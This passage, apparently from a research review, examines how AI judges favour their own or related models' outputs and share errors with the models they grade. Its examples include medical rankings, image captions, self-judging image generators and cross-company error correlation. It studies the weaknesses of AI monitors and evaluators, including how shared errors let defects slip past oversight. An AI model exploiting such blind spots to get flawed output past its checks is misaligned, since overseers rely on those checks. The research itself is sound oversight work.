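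They then added the difference in predictability between the two answers to the regression. The coefficient for shared family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A shared family multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.35 before the adjustment and about 1.12 after it. Predictability also strongly predicted the verdict.

The team rightly warns against concluding that likelihood causes 61% of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can shift for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. A third factor, such as a shared preference for how answers are organized, could make a related model's text both easier to predict and more appealing. A clear, sensible answer may also be predictable because it is good. The team did not run the decisive experiment, which would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality, for instance by rewording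 it.

The remaining 0.116 is statistically significant, but it does not prove that a second cause exists. The likelihood measure covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. If a judge reacts to the predictability of the whole text, the measure will capture only part of that reaction, and the rest will still look like family preference. Shared false beliefs could also explain part of the 0.116.

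### Medical answers and equal-quality pairs

Ansari and colleagues found a larger effect in newer models. They gave 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

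This method, which Awuni and colleagues also use, holds the answer fixed while changing the judge, so a model gets no credit for writing well. The team also compared the scores from 0 to 5 that each judge gave its own answers with the scores from outside judges, and recorded how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Places higher than outside judges put the same answer | Score compared with outside judges (0 to 5 scale) | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
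|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | -0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | -0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

A simple win rate would be a misleading measure of self-preference here. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but most of the other judges also ranked Claude's answer first, so its bias by rank is moderate. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely ranked its own answer above a competitor's because its answers were the weakest in the group, but it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

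The main experiment hid the models' names from the judges. When the team showed the names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This weakens the idea that judges consciously side with themselves, and it means that hiding the names offers little protection against the bias. In the earlier summary experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the name labels on one dataset.

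Judges from the same family as the model that wrote an answer ranked it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes the model's rankings of its own answers, so the team cannot tell whether the judges favour related models' text or only their own.

The ranks also cannot show whether a judge prefers its own text or simply holds the same belief when it answers and when it judges. If GPT-5.6 Sol believes that a certain drug is the right first choice, it will recommend the drug when it answers and approve of it when it judges. If the other judges disagree, GPT-5.6 Sol will appear to overrate its own answer. It may be repeating its own mistake, or it may be the only judge on the panel that is right about the drug. Doctors could settle this, but their blinded review was still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published.

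Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models each answered 100 questions, and GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The team measured how often each judge chose its own answer from these pairs and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include its own answers.

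One study used only judges that could pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs where one answer was much better. This rule is sensible because a judge that chooses at random shows no self-preference but is still useless. Among the models tested, the more capable ones often showed as much self-preference as the less capable ones, or even more. Having judges compare the answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

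The method saves a great deal of human labour, but it relies on two other language models to judge which answers are equal in quality. Their scores differed by more than 0.25 on about half of the answers, so many pairs labelled equal probably weren't. Three experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample by quality, and their groupings agreed fairly well with the automatic labels, matching on 79.8% of pairs. But if both scoring models share a preference with the judge being tested, the method counts that preference as quality and makes the judge look fairer than it is.

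### Multimodal judges of image captions

Judges that can see images show the same tendency, at least when grading text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human reference captions and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores.

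To remove the effect of caption quality, they arranged the average scores in a grid with one column per judge and one row per caption writer. They first rescaled each column so that generous and strict judges had the same mean and spread, then rescaled each row in the same way because some writers produce better captions. A positive number in the resulting grid means that a judge rated a writer higher, relative to its own standards, than the other judges did.

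All 12 models had a positive number for their own captions, with and without the references. The highest was about 3.0, for InternVL2.5-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 0.49 and GPT-4o at 0.55 were among the lowest with references. The largest possible value in a row of 12 is about 3.3, which occurs when one judge disagrees with 11 others that all agree, so InternVL was nearly alone in its opinion of its own captions. Because these numbers are relative, a disagreement of a hundredth of a point can produce a 3 if the other 11 judges nearly agree. The figures therefore show that the bias is consistent but give little indication of its size in the original scores.

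In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. Koyama and colleagues present this as self-preference. It may be, but Gemini may instead have mistaken the wood for beehives again when it judged the caption, which would be a perceptual mistake and not a preference.

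The study also looked at four models built on a Qwen language model. Each can judge the other three, and 9 of the 12 resulting pairings were positive. These models come from different developers but share a base model, as do NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

Nine positive pairings out of 12 is suggestive but not conclusive. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would come up positive about 7% of the time. Only one other possible group of four models had more positive pairings, or a few did if there were ties, so the Qwen-based group stands out. But Koyama and colleagues also found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no publicly documented common base. They suggest that the two may share training data or similar standards for a good answer, but they cannot check this because much of the relevant information is secret.

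### When a relative of the judge wrote the training data

A judge can also favour a model that shares none of its weights. Developers often train a new model, called a student, on text written by an existing model. The student picks up some of that model's phrasing and habits, so if the same model or a relative later acts as judge, the student's answers may resemble what the judge would write. This problem is called preference leakage, and Awuni and colleagues cite a paper by Li and colleagues for it. Unlike in ordinary family preference, the judge and the student are related through training data.

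The generator and the judge could be the same model, one could be a further-trained version of the other, or they could be related models from the same developer. Their errors are likely to overlap most when they are the same model, and a developer can check for this overlap in the same way in all three cases.

For example, two student models start as identical copies of one base model. One trains on answers from a GPT model and the other on answers from a Gemini model, and people find the results equally good. If a GPT judge prefers the first student in 60% of comparisons, its rate is 10 points above the human rate of 50%. If a Gemini judge prefers the second student by the same margin, a real difference in quality cannot explain both verdicts. A developer with only the GPT judge would see a clear winner and might well release the first student.

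In the caption study, LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model, tended to favour the captions of two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image encoder to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. LLaVA-1.5 gave the two successors scores of 1.40 and 1.30, on the same scale where InternVL gave itself about 3.0.

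Koyama and colleagues think this inheritance is the likely reason. They did not train a version of LLaVA-OneVision without the borrowed descriptions, so they cannot separate the effect of that data from the effect of anything else the models have in common. A controlled test would need to compare versions trained with and without the descriptions, keeping the student's base model and the number of training examples the same.

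Veo 3 learned from captions written by Gemini, but a Gemini judge scoring Veo's videos is only partly comparable to a language model judging a related model's text. Veo used the captions to learn to make video, not to write like Gemini, so its output contains no familiar prose for the judge to prefer.

### Judges with no preference, or the opposite one

Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with human raters on questions in Indian languages. One part covered health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with answers from Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Some of the judges came from the same families as these models, so the team checked whether family preference could have distorted the results.

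For each question, they measured how far a judge's score for one answer lay above or below that judge's average for the three answers. They subtracted the same figure for the human scores to remove the part of the difference that people also saw. Then they subtracted the average result for all judges outside the family to remove anything about the answer that judges in general liked. The remainder should be family preference.

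Almost no preference for answers from the judges' own families remained. Sarvam judges favoured Sarvam answers by 0.028 standard deviations, Qwen judges marked Qwen answers down by 0.035, and Llama judges marked Llama answers down by 0.008. The team then repeated the calculation 20,000 times with the judges assigned to families at random. The random assignments produced a gap at least as large 58% of the time for Sarvam, 71% for Qwen and 95% for Llama.

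The result is stronger for Sarvam than for the others. If chance alone produces a gap of 0.035 or more 71% of the time, a Qwen gap would have had to reach nearly 0.2 standard deviations to stand out. That is roughly a shift of 8 percentage points in how often an answer wins a comparison, assuming that scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Awuni and colleagues measured a Qwen preference of 7.6 points, so this test could easily have missed one that size. For Sarvam, the threshold is nearer 4 points, so the test would probably have caught a preference as large as the one they measured for Qwen or Gemma.

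A real difference might also exist, for two reasons. The judges in this test rated answers on a scale instead of choosing between two of them, and a slight preference for familiar text can decide a close comparison without being enough to move a rating from 3 to 4. The judges' scores on these health questions also had almost no correlation with the human scores, about 0.09 on average. When judges and people agree so little, subtracting the human scores removes little of the real difference in quality and mostly adds noise.

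A judge that gives its own answers low scores can still favor them. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, 2.22 places higher than outside judges ranked them. Terra evidently scores strictly in general, but less strictly when scoring its own answers. Low scores from a Qwen judge for Qwen models, for example, would therefore be little evidence of whether it favors them unless we also knew how it scored other models.

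Some of the weak results remain after that check. In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues had the models act as doctors in conversations with a simulated patient. When the judges saw only the first two turns, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked their own conversations 0.10 and 0.04 places higher than the other judges did, which is not a clear preference. Averaged over all judges and four conversation lengths, the bias was 0.58 places, about half the bias for single answers. In the caption study, 3 of the 12 pairings among Qwen-based models were not positive.

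*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to prompts that involve early risks to children's safety. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rates each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and all three judges are also among the seven models that the benchmark ranks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7.0% of prompts and its newer relative Claude Fable 5 on 2.3%, the two lowest failure rates. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, at 58.0%.

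The team found that, on responses labelled by parents, the panel agreed with the parents about as well as the parents agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55 against 0.52. The judges are therefore unlikely to have ignored quality. Overall agreement cannot rule out a bias towards one family of models, though, because each model wrote only a small share of the responses. Testing for that would require splitting the human labels by the model that wrote each response and checking whether the panel is more lenient than people are towards Claude in particular.

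The weights make this more pressing. The final score is 70% Opus, 25% GPT-5.4 and 5% Gemini, and a response fails at 1.7 or above. The team chose these weights because they matched human labels best. If the judges give whole-number ratings, any response that Opus rates 2 or higher fails regardless of the other ratings. A response that Opus rates 1 passes unless GPT-5.4 gives it a 4 or 5, or gives it a 3 while Gemini gives it a 5. The other two judges could therefore seldom correct Opus if it was too lenient with Claude's responses. Leniency by GPT-5.4 toward its own responses would hardly affect the result, so its poor showing is not evidence that it judged itself fairly.

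In at least one published example, Opus seems to have been stricter with its own reply than the other judges were. A user mourns the loss of an older version of a chatbot, and Opus's gentle but sceptical reply scored exactly 1.7, a fail. Only two combinations of whole-number ratings give that score. Either Opus rated its own reply 2 and the other judges rated it 1, or Opus rated it 1, GPT-5.4 rated it 3 and Gemini rated it 5, the rating for illegal content or explicit grooming instructions. The first is far more plausible, and it means that Opus failed a reply of its own that both other companies' models would have passed.

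## One network that generates images and judges them

A language model that grades its own answer uses the same weights to write and to grade. An ordinary image generator can't grade anything, because it only turns text into pictures. A unified multimodal model can also answer questions about pictures, so a developer can use it to judge its own output. For example, after it draws three carrots, the developer can ask it whether the picture shows three carrots.

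Researchers who train a single network to generate images and judge them argue that it often recognises errors it cannot avoid making, even though using one network for both roles might seem likely to produce the same mistakes in each.

### What the two parts share

"One network" covers several designs. Janus-Pro breaks images into tokens and predicts them one at a time, as a language model predicts words, but the Janus models use separate encoders for input images and for images they generate. Bagel, the open model behind most of the results below, has separate groups of weights, called experts, for different kinds of data. The experts exchange information through shared attention. BLIP3o attaches an image generator to a vision-language model that stays frozen while the generator trains.

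Researchers disagree about how separate Bagel's parts for generating and understanding images are. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of more than 30 models, groups Bagel with those whose parts share parameters, because its developers trained both abilities together. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), who developed a training method called UniCorn, describe the parts as decoupled, but their results show that the parts can still affect each other. When they trained Bagel only to draw, its score on a perception test fell from 1,685 to 311. In a similar run by Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, the score fell only from 1,687 to 1,682, probably because they updated just the weights used for drawing.

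### How SRUM turns scores into training

SRUM first has Bagel generate images for prompts about colours, numbers and spatial arrangements. A separate segmentation model marks possible objects, and Bagel's reading part checks the marked regions against the prompt. It then scores each region and the overall layout from -1 to 1. SRUM rescales the layout score to between 0 and 1.

The network then trains on its own images again, with some regions counting more than others. Written as a single weight, the training objective comes to:

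weight of a region = layout score × region score + 0.5

A positive weight trains the network to reproduce the region, and a negative weight pushes it away from what it drew. The 0.5 keeps the network from drifting too far from its existing output.

For one image generated from the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", the reading part scored the layout 1.00, the horse 0.95, the microwave 0.50 and the floor 0. Ignoring overlaps between regions, the weights are 1.45 for the horse, 1.0 for the microwave and 0.5 for the floor. If the horse had five legs and the reading part missed the extra leg, training would reinforce the five-legged horse almost three times as strongly as the floor.

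A bad region gets a negative weight only if the product of its score and the image's layout score is below -0.5. A region scored -0.9 in an image with a layout score of 0.5 still has a weight of 0.05. SRUM's judge therefore reduces the influence of low-scoring images instead of screening them out of the training data.

### Who measured the gains

Jin and colleagues report that SRUM raised Bagel's score on T2I-CompBench from 82.18 to 88.37, but Bagel wrote out its reasoning before drawing only for the second score. When both scores use the same setting, the gain is 4.37 points without written reasoning and 3.91 with it. BLIP3o gained 1.09 points.

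Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL assigned these scores. Wen and colleagues list Qwen2.5 as Bagel's language backbone, so the evaluator shares a maker and model generation with part of the network it was grading. In the study of 12 multimodal models, judges built on Qwen language models tended to favour each other's captions, and something similar could happen with images. Jin and colleagues treat the evaluator as an objective measure, comparable to accuracy in a classification test.

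Scores from older tools, based on models such as CLIP and BLIP, also improved. Across the six categories that both methods scored, Bagel without written reasoning gained an average of 2.5 points on the older tools and 3.6 with Qwen. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older tools' difficulty with complex prompts. That is plausible, but the gains for shape and texture were larger on the older tools than with Qwen. On GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, the average over six categories rose only from 0.847 to 0.853.

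On T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require some reasoning, more than half of Bagel's gain came from retraining on its own images. Bagel scored 43.82 before training, 45.37 after training on those images without the judge's scores, and 46.75 after SRUM, which used the same images with them. The judge's scores therefore added 1.38 points.

The best evidence in SRUM for self-judging is a comparison with outside judges. The final score was 88.37 with Bagel's own reading part as the judge and 88.01 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Bagel's scores also correlated better with the final evaluator's, at 0.58 against 0.43 for the outside judge. The evaluator is a Qwen model, so if a shared model family explained all the agreement, the Qwen judge should have agreed with it more closely than Bagel did. But the difference in final scores is tiny, and agreement with the evaluator does not show that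 either judge was right.

*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence from X-Omni, another unified model. The reward is the probability that the network assigns to the original prompt when given its own image. If the prompt asks for three benches and the image shows two, the word "three" should become less probable and the reward should fall. By design, the method uses the kind of likelihood that may bias text judges towards their own writing.

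X-Omni's score on GenEval, as measured by object detectors, rose from 0.68 to 0.81. On a harder version of the test, scored by GPT-4.1, its score rose by 43.3% in relative terms. The object detectors and GPT-4.1 are separate from the network and are not Qwen models, so the self-judging must have caught some real defects.

### When the judge trains on its own verdicts

UniCorn gives Bagel a larger role in its own training. Bagel writes 5,000 prompts, generates eight images for each, and scores every image from 0 to 10. UniCorn drops all eight images if the best one scores below 7, so here the judge does screen the output.

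The remaining data trains Bagel to interpret images as well as generate them. Bagel learns to generate the winning images, describe them, reproduce its earlier judgments, and turn a losing image into a winning one. This training is meant to help Bagel use its understanding of images when it generates them. Without the interpretation tasks, its perception score collapsed, as described above.

These exercises can also create shared errors. If Bagel draws six frogs for a prompt that asks for seven and the judge passes the image, the description exercise uses the prompt as the correct answer. Bagel is then trained both to draw six frogs when asked for seven and to read six frogs as seven. SRUM's reading part, by contrast, isn't trained on the scores it gives.

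UniCorn raised Bagel's score from 82.2 to 88.5 on CompBench and from 78 to 82 on GenEval. Han and colleagues also applied the method to Janus-Pro, whose parts are more tightly coupled, and its scores rose by 2.7 to 7.0 points on three tests.

They also tried a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to build the training data in Bagel's place. The results depended on the test:

| Test | Training data built by Bagel | Training data built by Qwen3-VL-235B |
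|---|---|---|
| TIIF (following prompts) | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| WISE (world knowledge) | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| OneIG (broad image quality) | 42.6 | 44.9 |
| UniCycle (drawing, then reading back) | 46.5 | 40.0 |

The first three rows show no clear winner. The self-trained version is far ahead only on UniCycle, a test Han and colleagues designed. The model draws an image from a prompt and answers questions about that image, and a language model compares the answers with the prompt. Han and colleagues take the 6.5-point lead as a sign that self-training coordinates the two abilities better.

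The self-trained version's advantage on UniCycle could also mean that its image generation and image reading have learned to agree on mistakes. If the prompt asks for seven frogs, a model that draws six and reads them as seven passes. UniCycle is based on TIIF's prompts, but the self-trained version has no lead on TIIF, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges the images. Part of the UniCycle advantage may come from better image reading, which would be a real improvement. Human counts of the frogs would distinguish the two explanations.

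### How far apart reading and drawing are

If a network understands images much better than it generates them, it can catch many of its own errors. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with an image. In one question, the model sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini graded the answers against references, and it agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

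The team summarised the results in a gap score from 0 to 100, calculated with item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Bagel scored 71.5. The other models ranged from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2, so none of the models came close to using the same knowledge equally well in both forms.

Bagel answered 88.2% of world-knowledge questions correctly in words and 58.5% in images. But on questions about following instructions to edit an image, it did better in images, with 75.7% correct against 59.2% in words. A judge that does worse than the generator on these tasks may well reject good images or pass bad ones.

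A gap score also cannot show how often both parts fail on the same question. The percentages that Wang and colleagues publish for each part, and for success in both, make it possible to work this out. For Bagel:

| Type of question | Drawing fails | Reading fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 41.5% | 11.8% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Numbers | 91.6% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
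| Following instructions | 24.3% | 40.9% | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 60.9% |

Within each type, the two parts fail together only slightly more often than they would by chance. The same calculation gives similar results for two other open models, Show-o2 and OneCAT. This is good evidence that shared weights need not lead to shared errors. The published table contains at least one error, because it shows the model UniPic2 succeeding in both forms on more reasoning questions than it got right in images.

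The overlap is larger when the four types are pooled with equal weight. Both parts then fail on 38.9% of questions, compared with 31.5% if their failures were independent overall. Most of the excess arises because questions about numbers and reasoning are hard for both parts, as liquids were for the generator and judge in the escape-rate example.

Independent errors also don't help much on the number questions. When Bagel's drawing fails there, its reading fails too in 84% of cases, because it fails on almost all of these questions. Yet SRUM and UniCorn both produced large gains on T2I-CompBench's counting prompts. Checking whether a picture contains the four apples in the prompt is presumably easier than working out an unknown number and then swapping it with another.

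Another experiment suggests why the errors overlap so little. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three unified models on deliberately false labels, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker. Training the reading part changed what the models called things but left their drawings almost the same, and training the drawing part had the opposite effect. The test covered only about 100 facts, but it indicates that an error learned by one part after the main training often does not spread to the other.

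### The defects that self-judging leaves behind

Wang and colleagues tested whether Bagel's reading part could answer the question. They did not test whether it could find defects in the picture that Bagel drew in response, which is a different task. A model that cannot name the author of a novel will probably not notice that it drew the wrong person, but it may still notice that the portrait has three ears. SRUM does not report how many faulty images the reading part passed, which would directly measure how often it misses defects.

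Higher scores after training cannot replace that count. For example, 30% of a model's images might be defective, with missing objects in 20% and malformed hands in the other 10%. If the reading part catches every missing object but misses all the malformed hands, training might cut missing objects to 5% while malformed hands stay at 10%. The share of images without defects then rises from 70% to 85%, but the share of defective images that the reading part misses doubles from 33% to 67%. SRUM could make the hands worse, since it gives extra weight to regions that the reading part scores highly.

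Adding image generation to a vision-language model may also weaken its judgement. Wen and colleagues tested unified models on 3,000 questions about images and compared each with the vision-language model it was built from, or with the nearest substitute. Most unified models did worse. OmniGen2, for instance, scored 32.0% when it answered directly, while its base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 34.5%. Bagel was an exception, scoring 35.8% against 33.4% for the model substituted for its base.

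### Shared base and shared architecture

Wen and colleagues also asked whether related unified models have similar strengths and weaknesses. For each of the 30 kinds of task in their benchmark, they subtracted the base model's score from the unified model's. They then ranked the tasks by gain for each model and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

Models with the same base agreed strongly, and much more than models that shared only a method of making images, such as predicting tokens or gradually removing noise. The main text reports this in words and a colour-coded map, without coefficients, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Wen and colleagues conclude that the representations inherited from a base model matter more than the type of generator attached to it.

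The subtraction probably exaggerates the agreement. If three models' scores vary independently with equal variance, the gains of two of them over the third still have a correlation of 0.5, because the third model's score is subtracted in both. Four of the models built on Qwen2.5-VL also keep its weights frozen, so they process images with largely the same network. JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL have identical scores in all seven task categories even though their comparison models differ, apparently because of a copying error.

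The conclusion is still plausible, and if it is right, architecture is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Unlike Bagel, Qwen2.5-VL cannot generate images, but both come from the same line of language models. However, correlated gains are weak evidence of shared errors. Comparing the models' wrong answers to the same questions, rather than their gains over a base, would give stronger evidence.

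## Language models from different companies that make the same mistakes

A developer who worries that a judge shares the generator's errors can switch to a judge from another company. The new judge will not share the generator's weights and usually will not share its base model, but it can still make the same mistakes. The four models that failed together on GPQA questions are an example. Most evidence on how common shared mistakes are comes from multiple-choice tests, where every question has an answer key and researchers can compare wrong answers exactly.

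### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. The first contains answers by 349 models, mostly open ones, to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The second contains answers by 71 models from 15 companies to 14,042 four-option questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

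Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. The team therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option. On HELM, models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, chance agreement was 12.7% and the models averaged 42.3%.

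Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because question writers try to make the wrong options plausible, and some are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose option B and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options, two unrelated models will still agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The 60% accurately describes how often two models make the same mistake on these questions, but it is weaker evidence that they have a flaw in common.

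Some pairs of models agreed so often that tempting wrong options cannot explain it. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were some 3,000 of these questions, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Anyone who used one to check the other because they came from different companies would have had practically no check.

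### Maker, architecture and accuracy

To find out what predicts the overlap, the team ran a regression over all pairs of models. It estimates how much each feature adds to the agreement rate while the other features stay fixed. Putting typical values into the published coefficients gives these predictions for how often two models agree when both are wrong:

| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
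|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Same company and same base architecture, average accuracy | no data on architecture | 54% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 74% | 45% |

On HELM, how much two models' errors correlate depends far more on their accuracy than on who made them. Two good models from rival companies share more of their errors than two average models from one company. On Hugging Face, where many entries are further-trained versions of the same few base models, ancestry matters more. Larger models also have more correlated errors, but size makes almost no difference once accuracy is held fixed. The reported standard errors are probably too small, because the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

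For the resumes, Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies and only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a gap that could be chance. The 0.65 probably overstates how much error the models share, because the same human rating was subtracted from every model's rating. If the person rating a resume was too harsh, all 20 models appear to overrate it.

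### One model's answers as the key

The team then tested the effect of using a model's answers in place of the answer key. On HELM, they took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked every other model right whenever it gave the judge's answer. The judge then passes a wrong answer if it made the same error, and fails a right answer if it got the question wrong itself.

For illustration, suppose the judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right.

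| Model being graded | True accuracy | Both wrong, same answer | Model right, judge wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, from another company | 60% | 96 of 160 | 40 | 65.6% |
| Weaker, from the judge's company | 60% | 144 of 160 | 40 | 70.4% |
| Stronger, from another company | 90% | 48 of 80 | 120 | 82.8% |

The judge's miss rate is 24% for the unrelated weak model (96 of its 400 wrong answers) and 36% for the related one. Similarly, on HELM, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases by much more when they came from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error for each pairing of judge and model against true answers, which the escape-rate formula also requires.

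### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

The judge in that experiment never reads the other model's answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that do. They first needed a way to measure how similar two models are, apart from both being accurate. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

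CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a value near 1 means they are almost interchangeable.

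Take two models that each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, and treat each as certain of its answer. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. CAPA then depends on where their errors fall:

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong option | Both right | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| 10 | 6 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 15 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

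A leaderboard would show 80% for both models in every row.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives the first of two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two questions, and another gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models favor the first option each time, and it is correct on only one of the questions. Observed agreement is 0.61, chance agreement is 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21. If both models had been certain of the same choices, CAPA would have been 1.

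CAPA combines error overlap on good and bad items, which a screen needs to measure separately. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that two models' errors can be correlated to different degrees on good items and on bad ones, and that a pooled measure mixes the two. Shared errors on bad items let defects through, while shared errors on good items only waste usable output.

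### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models the same 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a key.

Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the version of the questions with an answer key, 51% to 41%. Across all the models, the correlation between the scores a judge gave and the models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84.

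Much of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to a range from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Squaring those figures gives the share of the remaining variation in scores that similarity accounts for, which is 12% to 42%. The effect was significant for all nine judges. The control for accuracy is imperfect, since a model may do better in free text than its multiple-choice result implies.

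Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after interviewers' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But as with the medical rankings, a shared false belief would produce the same scores as a preference for familiar answers.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity (CAPA) to models from other developers in its group. Similarity increased with accuracy on both benchmarks, in line with the HELM regression.

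### Hard questions or a common flaw

Goel and colleagues tested whether strong models fail on the same questions only because the ones they still get wrong are the hardest. They split the questions by difficulty and found that similarity was about the same at every level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different result with much of the same leaderboard data. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every answer option and the ability of every model, then looked for agreement beyond what those estimates predict. The excess correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. The results probably differ because CAPA assumes that models' wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, even within a difficulty level, whereas estimating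 a difficulty for each option accounts for some wrong options being more popular than others.

This does not prove that the shared errors come from hard questions. When Jo and colleagues fitted their model to OpenAI's models alone, the OpenAI models looked nearly independent of each other, which is hard to believe. The method had recorded any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared only when Jo and colleagues added models from other companies for comparison. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. If every company's models share a flaw, data from those models cannot distinguish the flaw from question difficulty.

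If the generator and the judge both wrongly choose option B, the defect gets through, whether B misleads everyone or only current language models. The difference matters mainly when choosing a remedy. If B would mislead any model, switching to a judge from another company will not help, and the developer needs human reviewers or a programmed test.

### Frontier models in 2026

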